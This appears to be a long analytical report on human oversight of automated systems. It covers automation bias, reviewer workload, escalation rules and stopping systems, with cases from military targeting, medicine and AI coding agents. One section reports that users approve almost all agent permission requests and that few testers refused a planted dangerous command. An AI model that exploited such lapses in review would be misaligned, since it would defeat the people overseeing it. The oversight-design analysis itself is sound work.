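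Kahn and colleagues think that military education may explain the cadets' advantage, though they accept that their data can't prove it. The cadets were much better at the task itself. In the untimed practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove such a large difference. The civilians also took part in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots became popular. In the adjusted data, knowing more about AI did not predict fewer errors. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier curve, although a linear model can miss a curved relationship.

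The cadets changed their answers more often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still undergoing tests (4.6%). The civilians' rates were almost the same under both descriptions, at 11.7% and 11.4%. An organisation could therefore help trained operators by telling them how well a system has done on cases like the one they are judging.

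Both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often than they switched to wrong advice, although some members may have been confident in their first answer. Rejecting a correct output can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

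The evidence on clinicians is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they knew little about and had no stake in, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The studies in which experts did something close to their real work found much weaker bias or none.

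A study of mammograms is a serious exception. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the very experienced misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong this often, but the radiologists were doing something very close to their ordinary work.

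*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts judged 20 images alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but experts switched from a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice, at a rate of about 7%. This measure is stricter than Shaw and Nave's because it leaves out everyone who would have been wrong anyway.

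The pathologists made half their estimates under time pressure. The deadline made the errors larger, because the experts moved further towards the AI's figure when they were short of time. As with Shaw and Nave's puzzles, it didn't make people switch to wrong answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier experiments have found both more and less reliance on automation under time pressure. More time is therefore unlikely to stop operators deferring to a machine, although it will give those who already doubt the machine a better chance of finding the right answer.

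### The formula for what a reviewer adds

A reviewer who catches some errors will usually refuse some good outputs too. Let

- p be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong;
- h be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches;
- f be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly refuses.

Suppose a share p of a system's outputs are wrong, and a reviewer rejects a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the good ones. The reviewer reduces the share of all outputs that are wrong but still acted on from p to p(1−h), but the organisation also loses the good outputs the reviewer rejects, which are a share f(1−p) of the total.

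Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are wrong, and its reviewer catches 20% of the errors and rejects 5% of the good outputs. The reviewer then stops 20 of the 100 errors and rejects 45 of the 900 good outputs. Of the 935 outputs the reviewer approves, 80 are wrong, which is 8.6%, compared with 10% before review. Someone further up the chain who sees the reviewer's signature therefore has little more reason to trust the output than if nobody had checked it.

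This reviewer stops 20 errors but refuses 45 good outputs, so having one is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.25 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, before counting the reviewer's time. A strike on the wrong house obviously does. If the system improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the same reviewer stops 2 errors and refuses about 50 good outputs, so an error must do about 25 times as much harm. In practice, h would probably fall too. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

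The table applies Shaw and Nave's results to 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong.

| | Errors caught (h) | Good outputs refused (f) | Errors that pass | Good outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 20% | 5% | 80 | 45 |
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 80 | 66 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% | 75 | 177 |
| Second experiment, 30 seconds | 27.7% | 32.6% | 72 | 293 |
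| Third experiment, no incentives or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 80 | 112 |
| Third experiment, incentives and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 58 | 70 |

These figures are only a rough guide to real reviewers, since they describe people who chose to ask a chatbot about a puzzle. Any rejection of a wrong answer also counts as a catch, even if the participant then gave another wrong answer. With the 30-second limit, participants let through almost as many errors as without it, but lost many more good outputs. Some of these losses are probably answers that participants had no time to enter. An organisation that counted only the errors its reviewers let through would miss these losses.

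### The reports about Lavender

The best-known allegation of hasty review in war concerns Lavender, Israeli software that reportedly scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, personnel in the first weeks of the war often spent about 20 seconds on each target that Lavender proposed before authorising a bombing. They mainly checked that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers also said the army knew, from a manual check of several hundred selections, that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

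The Israeli army denied this, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful under international law and the army's own rules.

Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by The Washington Post, think the early accounts of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence human commanders were willing to accept. They say this only in a footnote and don't examine the evidence in detail. The original allegation rests on anonymous sources, and the denial comes from the army they accuse. Records of how long reviewers spent on each target, and how many they rejected, could largely settle the matter, but neither side has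 published any.

If the sources are right, the length of the check was only part of the problem. Checking the target's sex can catch an error only if the target is a woman. If 5 of the 100 wrong targets in every 1,000 are women, h is 5%, and the other 95 pass however carefully the reviewer looks. A man with the same name as a militant would pass every time. But if an analyst had already spent hours on each case, as the army's account suggests, 20 seconds might be enough for a final confirmation.

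If Kahn and colleagues are right, the important decision is where to set the score at which a person becomes a target. A commander who lowers it gets more targets and more mistakes, and so has accepted a number of wrongful deaths before any reviewer opens a file. An inquiry that looked only at the reviewers would miss the commander, who is most responsible.

### Ways to reduce deference

One remedy is to have operators record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this with two other ways of making people think first: delaying the advice and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding an explanation to the AI's answer did, but didn't eliminate it. People liked these designs less, and the benefit was greatest for those who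 enjoy thinking hard.

Deciding first can also make people stubborn. When Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this on 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional answer agreed less with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. If they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In the formula, both h and f went up. Deciding first also requires the operator to do the whole task without help, so the machine saves little work. The extra work is worth it for a planned strike, but a clerk checking thousands of payments could do it only for a sample.

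A requirement to give reasons works differently, because the operator sees the advice first but must then defend the decision. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people made fewer automation bias errors if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for other things, such as speed, did not have the same benefit. Written reasons take time, and a hurried operator can copy them from the machine's summary. To prevent this, the form could require one fact from a source the machine didn't cite.

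According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, explanations of an AI's output don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong recommendation more. The review also notes that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. An explanation makes an output easier to verify only if it points to something the operator can quickly look up.

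*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra work. Many review screens add this kind of work by requiring one click to approve but a form to refuse. Making both equally easy would take almost no effort, though it would probably increase mistaken refusals as well as correct ones.

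Of the remedies here, feedback combined with incentives has the clearest measured benefit. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, it raised h from 20.0% to 42.3% and lowered f from 12.4% to 7.8%. But feedback requires someone to know the right answer. A bank usually learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, while a targeting officer may never learn who was in a building. Feedback that arrives months later, or only after disasters, is also unlikely to work as well as a message after every puzzle.

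The effect of training is less certain. The comparison between cadets and civilians is encouraging but can't isolate it. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A trained operator may therefore question a false alarm and still overlook a missile the system never reported. Training about AI doesn't make doctors immune to automation bias either. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), the abstract of a KAUST talk on four studies, concludes that language models can make doctors considerably more accurate, but that doctors remain vulnerable to the bias when the models are wrong.

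Adding a second reviewer may not prevent these errors. In the same experiment by Skitka and colleagues, two-person crews were as likely as one person to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Knowing someone else's verdict can also change how an expert reads the evidence. In 2006 Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier, but said the prints came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly matched a suspect. Four of the five no longer called their pair a match.

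A second reviewer should work without seeing the first one's verdict. If each independently catches 20% of errors and either can refuse an output, 64 out of 100 errors pass, compared with 80 for a single reviewer. But two reviewers also refuse about 88 good outputs instead of 45, and the work nearly doubles. The gain shrinks if both start from the machine's conclusion, so where the stakes justify the extra work, the second reviewer should see only the original evidence.

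## Setting how many outputs one operator oversees

Most remedies for automation bias take operators time. An analyst can record their own judgement before seeing the machine's in ten cases a day, but not in several hundred. An organisation therefore has to decide how many outputs each person oversees, and two short calculations can help. One is for systems that work alone for a while and then need attention, such as drones. The other is for a stream of cases that each need a review, such as suspicious payments or proposed targets.

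### How many systems one person can supervise

The first calculation divides the time a system can be left alone by the time each intervention takes, and adds one:

N = NT / IT + 1

where

- N is the number of systems one person can supervise;
- NT is how long a system can run before its performance falls below an acceptable level;
- IT is how long the operator needs to restore it.

If a drone can fly alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, one operator can oversee six drones. While the first drone flies alone, the operator has time to help the other five before the first needs help again.

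Roboticists devised the formula for ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, objected that it leaves out waiting. A drone may have to wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. They add this waiting time, WT, to the time for the intervention:

N = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

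If drones wait 3 minutes on average, the answer falls from 6 to 3.

In the example, each drone takes up 2 minutes of the operator's time in every 12, so six drones would keep the operator busy every minute, even without any waiting. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Five drones would keep the operator busy 83% of the time and four 67%, so four is a safer starting point than six.

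The formula assumes that the systems are identical and independent, and that the operator solves one problem at a time. Someone also has to decide what performance is acceptable, since a drone can be left alone longer under a lower standard. Waiting times usually grow as an operator takes on more drones, so a figure measured with three drones can't justify assigning an operator six. Cummings and Mitchell treat their result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

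In one test, 12 people, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. Unexpected events forced the operators to change their plans 7 times in one half-hour session and 13 times in the other. Four versions of the software gave different amounts of help. The most automated one armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

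Most of the waiting happened because operators hadn't noticed that a drone needed them, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. In the harder session, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could oversee by 36% with the most automated software and by up to 67% with other versions. One version highlighted busy periods in advance and suggested schedule changes, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is better evidence that waiting matters than of which software is best.

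Researchers still use the basic formula. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for controlling inspection drones, used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for testing. In trial runs, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and a manual takeover took about 38 seconds, including 5 to grasp the situation. If every intervention took that long, one person could supervise about seven drones.

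The formula fits AI agents less well. If a coding agent works alone for 20 minutes and its result takes 10 minutes to review, the formula gives a limit of three agents. But two agents may edit the same files, so they aren't independent. An agent that has misunderstood its task may also keep working with no sign of trouble, so nobody knows how long it is safe to leave it alone.

### Why a nearly full schedule misses deadlines

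A reviewer who handles 15 cases an hour on average might seem able to take on 14. But if cases arrive at random and review times also vary at random, the chance that a case takes longer than a time t is

e^(−(μ−λ)t)

where

- μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour;
- λ is the number that arrive per hour;
- t is the time limit in hours, from a case's arrival to the end of its review;
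- e is a constant, about 2.718.

The table gives the results for a reviewer with μ = 15 and a limit of 30 minutes.

| Arrivals per hour | Time the reviewer is busy | Average time per case | Cases over 30 minutes | Cases finished on time per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 8% | 9.2 |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 22% | 9.3 |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 61% | 5.5 |

The delays depend on μ−λ, the reviewer's spare capacity. Suppose a difficult case leaves a backlog of four. With 10 arrivals an hour, the reviewer can work through five extra cases an hour, so the backlog clears in about 48 minutes. With 14 arrivals, clearing it takes about four hours, and another difficult case will probably arrive before then. Quiet minutes earlier in the day don't help, because nobody can review a case before it arrives.

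A strict deadline therefore requires a reviewer who is often idle. To keep late cases below 1%, this reviewer must accept fewer than six cases an hour and will be busy less than 40% of the time. A manager who doesn't know the reason may well see the idle time as waste and send more work.

The formula assumes that the reviewer takes cases in order and that the arrival rate stays constant. If alerts come in bursts, as they might during a cyberattack, more cases will be late, so planners should use the arrival rate of the busiest hour. More uniform review times would reduce the delays. The formula also assumes that the reviewer never hurries. Reviewers with a growing backlog often hurry, so their records may show few late cases even though their checks have become superficial.

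### A company that doubled its developers' output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

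The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. By these figures, the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

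Among the changes that people still reviewed, the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary. But these measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may see smaller increases in output.

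Open-source projects show a similar decline in review among the heaviest users of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that had no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears once the analysis weights the changes by contributor. Among the most automated contributors, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. This suggests that the problem lies more with people who submit a lot of AI-written code than with AI-written code in general.

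### How users approve and interrupt an AI agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can request permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

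A test with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with an automated check. But a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission checks switched off.

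More experienced users rely less on approval before action and more on supervision with veto. In Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users who had completed around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users automatically approved every action rose from about 20% to over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026).

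This may be a sensible use of attention, since someone who watches an agent's general direction can notice a misunderstanding that no single command reveals. But an interruption comes too late if a command deletes a database in a second. The figures also don't show how many interruptions caught an error. And people who still use the product after hundreds of sessions may have differed from other users at the start.

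### Target volume in Ukraine

In June 2026 Ukrainian troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in Delta, the country's battlefield management system, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). That is about one strike every 13 seconds. If a central office spent 10 minutes checking each strike beforehand, the checks would take about 1,100 hours a day. If reviewers were busy for two-thirds of each eight-hour shift, the office would need about 200 of them each day.

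An army could find 200 people to do the checks, or leave them to the many drone crews, each of which handles only a small part of the total. Most of the systems still have an operator who must approve an attack or can stop it, according to The Cipher Brief. The number of strikes therefore doesn't show that operators are overloaded. Showing that would require published figures on how many targets each person handles and how long the checks take.

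Finding targets takes far more labour than approving strikes. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. If each lasted half an hour, watching them all would take about 4,700 people working eight-hour shifts. Delta's built-in Avengers software therefore searches the video for enemy equipment. Delta's AI took 2.2 seconds on average to detect equipment and was 70% accurate for unique units, according to an older Euromaidan Press report, *Data-driven warfare*. People can correct a false detection, but they may never see a vehicle that the software misses.

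Ukraine also rewards volume. The ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* describes how units earn points for each verified strike and can exchange them for drones and other equipment. Verification means that someone checks the result. But a crew that holds back because it doubts a target earns no points, so a commander who wants careful checks has to encourage them in some other way.

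### Ways to reduce the load

The table shows how different responses would affect the delays for the reviewer who can handle 15 cases an hour and receives 14.

| Response | Change in the example | Cases over 30 minutes | What the organisation gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | One reviewer gets all 14 | 61% | Timely decisions |
| More reviewers | Two share one queue | 0.2% | A second salary, with both idle about half the time |
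| Slower output | The system produces 10 | 8% | Four outputs an hour |
| Grouped approvals | Two plans of seven actions, 10 minutes per plan | 14% | A separate check of each action |
| Random sample | The reviewer checks seven | 2% | Any check on the other seven |
| Sorting by risk | The reviewer checks the seven riskiest | 2% | Errors in cases wrongly rated as safe |
| Machine screening | Software clears ten and passes on four | 0.4% | Errors the software misses |
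| Watching for patterns | The reviewer studies totals and trends | No case waits | The chance to stop a single error |

Extra reviewers help most when they share a queue, though finding qualified people is difficult. If two reviewers have separate queues of 14 cases an hour each, 61% of cases are late. Sharing one queue of 28 cases an hour reduces that to 38%, because neither reviewer sits idle while the other has a backlog.

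A software company or a headquarters planning strikes on fixed targets can often slow the system down so that operators have time for every check. A ship's crew can't slow down incoming missiles, so it has to find another way to fit its checks into the time available.

People may think more carefully about actions when they review them as a group. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, but only 3% of individual requests. A plan shows what the actions are for, which probably makes it easier to judge, although users may also reject plans for reasons of taste. Grouping works best if the actions serve one purpose and the system can't depart from the plan without new approval. A reviewer who approves a list of 50 unrelated buildings with one signature doesn't get this benefit.

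When the workload is too large, people may start choosing cases for themselves. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to find mistakes in an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline grades or the AI's known weaknesses, though some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. An organisation should therefore set the priorities itself. It should also plan for risky cases to take longer. If the seven riskiest cases in the table average 6 minutes each instead of 4, the share that is late rises from 2% to 22%.

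In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that human testers approved. The testers refused only 6 that the check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have blocked less than one percentage point more than the check alone. The comparison includes only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

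AI screening doesn't necessarily make reviewers feel less overloaded. In a survey of developers described in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. Overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt such tools, which could hide a benefit. The paper also describes one company, StrongDM, that instructs its agents that people must not review code.

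Watching for patterns in the outputs works well for a bank that processes thousands of similar payments and soon learns which were fraudulent. It works much less well for military targeting, because even a doubled error rate can take hundreds of strikes to detect, and this kind of monitoring does not protect the people hit by mistake in the meantime.

### What a random sample finds and misses

If a headquarters produces 10,000 target records a month and its software enters a wrong date in 500 of them, a reviewer who checks 200 records at random will see about ten of the wrong dates, and will almost certainly see at least one. If the software also labels a school as a barracks in 2 of the records, the reviewer has only about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of those two.

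If the software makes two such mistakes a month, the reviewer will take about two years on average to find the first one, and by then about 50 schools will have been on the list. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two schools in a given month, the reviewer would have to check about 7,800 records. Finding no mislabelled schools in a sample of 200 rules out, at 95% confidence, only error rates above about 1.5%, or 150 records a month.

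Random samples are still useful for frequent errors. The reviewer corrects only ten of the 500 wrong dates, but those ten may be enough for engineers to find the cause and prevent the rest.

Sorting by risk gives the reviewer a better chance of finding the schools. The reviewer could compare all 10,000 records with a map and check every building near a known school or hospital. If there are 150 of these, there is still time to check 50 others. But if the map is outdated, both schools could be left out of the group. The software's confidence can't replace the map, because it may be just as high for a mislabelled school.

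The other 50 checks should therefore be a random sample of the records that the sorting rated as safe. This sample is very unlikely to include a rare error. But if the sorting wrongly rated 5% of those records as safe, the reviewer has a 92% chance of seeing at least one and can then find out why the sorting missed it.

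## Escalating a decision and stopping a system in action

Even when an organisation plans the workload well, an operator will sometimes face a case they can't judge. They can guess, or they can escalate the case, which means passing the decision to someone with more authority, knowledge or time. Escalation takes time and that person may also be wrong, so operators need a rule for when it is worthwhile.

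### When to pass a decision up

An operator should escalate when

(1−p)·L > c + q·L

where

- p is the operator's chance of being right;
- L is the loss from an error;
- c is the cost of escalating, including the delay;
- q is the superior's chance of being wrong.

The left side is the expected loss if the operator decides, and the right side is the expected loss if the superior does. Suppose L is 100, c is 5 and q is 2%. The expected loss from escalating is then 5 + 2 = 7, so the operator should escalate when less than 93% sure. Escalating lowers the expected loss by 3 if the operator is 90% sure, but raises it by 4 if the operator is 97% sure.

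The threshold rises with the loss from an error (L) and falls with the loss from escalating (c). If L is 1,000 and c is still 5, the operator should escalate when less than 97.5% confident. If the superior is hard to reach and c rises to 20, with L at its original 100, the threshold drops to 78%. If the decision window will close before the superior can answer, c may be as large as L, so escalating makes no sense.

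The superior's accuracy, q, should be estimated from the cases that operators find difficult. A superior who is right 98% of the time overall may be right only 90% of the time on those cases, which lowers the threshold from 93% to 85%. If the superior sees only the operator's summary, as with the Chinese ship, the superior may be right no more often than the operator.

### Chow's rule and learning to defer

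The escalation rule extends a 1970 result in pattern recognition by the engineer C. K. Chow, who worked out when a machine that classifies items, such as handwritten letters, should withhold an answer. If an error carries a loss of 1 and withholding an answer carries a loss of c, the machine should withhold its answer whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds c. This is the escalation rule with L = 1 and q = 0, so it assumes that whoever takes over the case never makes mistakes. In the example above, Chow's threshold would be 95%, but the escalation rule lowers it to 93% because the superior also makes mistakes.

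*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only needs to know whether its chance of being right is above a threshold, not the exact chance. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. Similarly, an operator may find it hard to say whether they are 88% or 91% sure, but the form only has to ask whether they would expect to be wrong more than 7 times in 100 such cases.

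"Learning to defer" trains a system to decide which cases to pass to a person. The training data contain each case, the right answer and an expert's answer. The system learns to predict both the right answer and whether the expert would get it right. For each new case, it compares its own chance of being right with the expert's, so q now varies from case to case. Suppose a system estimates a 90% chance that its reading of an X-ray is right, and L and c are again 100 and 5. If the radiologist is right 97% of the time on images like this one, the expected loss is 8 for deferring and 10 for deciding, so the system should defer. If the image is blurred and the radiologist is right only 85% of the time, the expected loss from deferring rises to 20, and the system should decide.

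One way to build such a system, described in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), is to train the classifier without regard to the expert, then estimate how uncertain each is and let the less uncertain one decide. The paper's own method trains the classifier and the deferral rule together, which an organisation can't do if it has bought a model that it can't retrain. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) deals with this situation for a model that can pass cases to a second model, and notes that the best rule is Chow's if the second model is always right. Researchers are still refining rules that they can add to finished models, and one of those in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) is also equivalent to Chow's.

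The weak point is the data about the expert. A system that learned from one radiologist's answers may defer wrongly to a colleague with different strengths. The expert's accuracy may also change once the system is in use, because they receive only difficult cases and perhaps more of them per hour.

### When confidence is misleading

Both rules depend on calibration, which means that stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If a calibrated operator says "90% sure" in 100 cases, about 90 of those answers are right.

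An operator who reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time will keep these cases, because 95% is above the 93% threshold. Over 100 cases, their errors cost 2,000, whereas escalating them all would have cost 700. An underconfident operator who reports 90% confidence but is right 99% of the time will escalate all 100 cases. This costs 700, whereas their errors would have cost 100, and it takes up the superior's time with easy cases.

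AI advice can make people's overconfidence worse, as it did in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A system that decides when to defer can also be overconfident about a kind of case that was missing from its training data, and may then fail to defer when it is wrong.

An organisation can correct some of the error with records of how confident operators were and how often they were right. If operators are right 80% of the time when they say they are 95% sure, and reach 93% only when they say 99%, the organisation can tell them to escalate whenever they are less than 99% sure. This works if operators are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. If they aren't, no threshold will help, and the organisation should use triggers that don't depend on confidence, such as two sources conflicting or nobody on the shift having seen a similar case.

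### Petrov's report

The escalation rule also assumes that all errors are equally harmful, but the errors Stanislav Petrov could have made differed enormously in the harm they could have done. In the early hours of 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile, followed by four more. Petrov later said he had thought there was about an even chance that the alarm was false.

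With p at 50%, the rule seems to require Petrov to pass the decision up. But his superiors would have had only minutes and much the same information, so their chance of error may have been close to his. Petrov did call them, but he reported a malfunction, so they received his judgement of the alarm as well as the alarm itself. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

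If he had been wrong to report a malfunction, radar would probably have detected the missiles some minutes later, and Soviet leaders would have lost part of their time to respond. If he had confirmed an attack that wasn't happening, they might have launched their own missiles. Reporting a malfunction was therefore safer even if a real attack and a false alarm were equally likely.

Petrov's role may have been smaller than popular accounts suggest. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single person could have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch required confirmation from several systems. That requirement would have been a good safeguard against an operator with worse judgement.

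An escalation form can include fields for the information Petrov supplied. The operator should record what the system reported, the evidence for and against it, a recommendation and the deadline for a decision. Without this information, the superior has to start the assessment again with less time.

### What silence should mean

The organisation has to choose in advance a no-answer rule, which sets what the system does if nobody answers an escalation before the deadline. Suppose the system proposes an action that is right with probability p. Let A be the loss from acting wrongly and W the loss from wrongly failing to act. The system should proceed without an answer only if the expected loss from acting, (1−p)·A, is less than the expected loss from not acting, p·W.

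For example, the same defence system on the same ship needs different defaults in different places for when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose the system is 90% sure that an object is an incoming missile, and failing to shoot down a real missile does 100 units of harm. Far from any air route, a mistaken shot wastes an interceptor and does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is then 0.1 from firing and 90 from not firing, so the system should fire by default. If friendly aircraft are returning to a base nearby, a mistaken shot might do 1,000 units of harm. That raises the expected harm from firing to 100, so the system should hold fire by default.

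| Silence means | Suitable when | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The action is hard to undo and another chance will probably come | A planned strike on a building | Losing a good opportunity |
| Hold | Little changes while the case waits | A suspicious payment | Cases pile up, and a long hold amounts to a refusal |
| Proceed | Waiting does more harm than a mistake, within limits that people have set | An interceptor against a missile | A broken link to the operator counts as consent |

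An adversary can exploit any rule for what a system does when its operator doesn't respond. Jamming the radio removes the operator's veto if silence means "proceed", and disables the defence if silence means "refuse". Before applying the rule, the system should try a second named person, over a separate link where possible. A decision put on hold also needs a deadline and someone who must decide by then. Otherwise, a benefit claim could wait a year without anyone having refused it.

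### The counter-drone memo

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September applies similar ideas to approvals, such as permission to use a radio frequency, connect a device to a network or field a weapon after a safety review. Every approval hurdle must have an owner, a deadline and an escalation route, according to ExecutiveGov. Officials must record delays and refusals they can't settle quickly and escalate them. If an approval authority doesn't respond within 30 days, the requester must notify the defence secretary's front office.

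If an official does not answer within 30 days, the request goes to someone more senior and is not treated as approved. This suits a safety review, because the official may have delayed over a difficult question about the equipment. Under the memo, officials are also to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, while the remaining documents are completed.

However, the pressure is mostly towards approval. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, which reprints the department's announcement, describes a duty to document every refusal and send the reasons to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work, but mentions no such duty for approvals. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department's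 memo also requires reviewers to treat any delay as an operational risk. A corrected version of 5 November has officials record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

That phrase describes only one of the two risks. Refusing a request may leave a base exposed to drones, but approving one carelessly may disrupt a nearby airport's radio. The department says the memo doesn't authorise compromises to public safety. It could make that easier to enforce by requiring a signed reason for approvals too, at least where a safety reviewer had objected.

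### How much a slow stop costs

If a system is already doing harm, the cost of stopping it late is roughly

loss = rate of harm × (time to notice + time to decide + time to take effect)

On 1 August 2012, an automated router at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, was supposed to fill 212 small customer orders. According to a later order against the firm by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the router instead sent millions of orders over 45 minutes, which led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million and came close to bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

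That is about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. If Knight had needed two minutes to notice the fault, three to decide and one to switch off the router, it would have lost about $61 million. At the same rate, a firm that could afford to lose $3 million would have had about 18 seconds to do all three. These figures are approximate, because the rate varied and Knight also lost money afterwards, when it sold shares it had never meant to buy.

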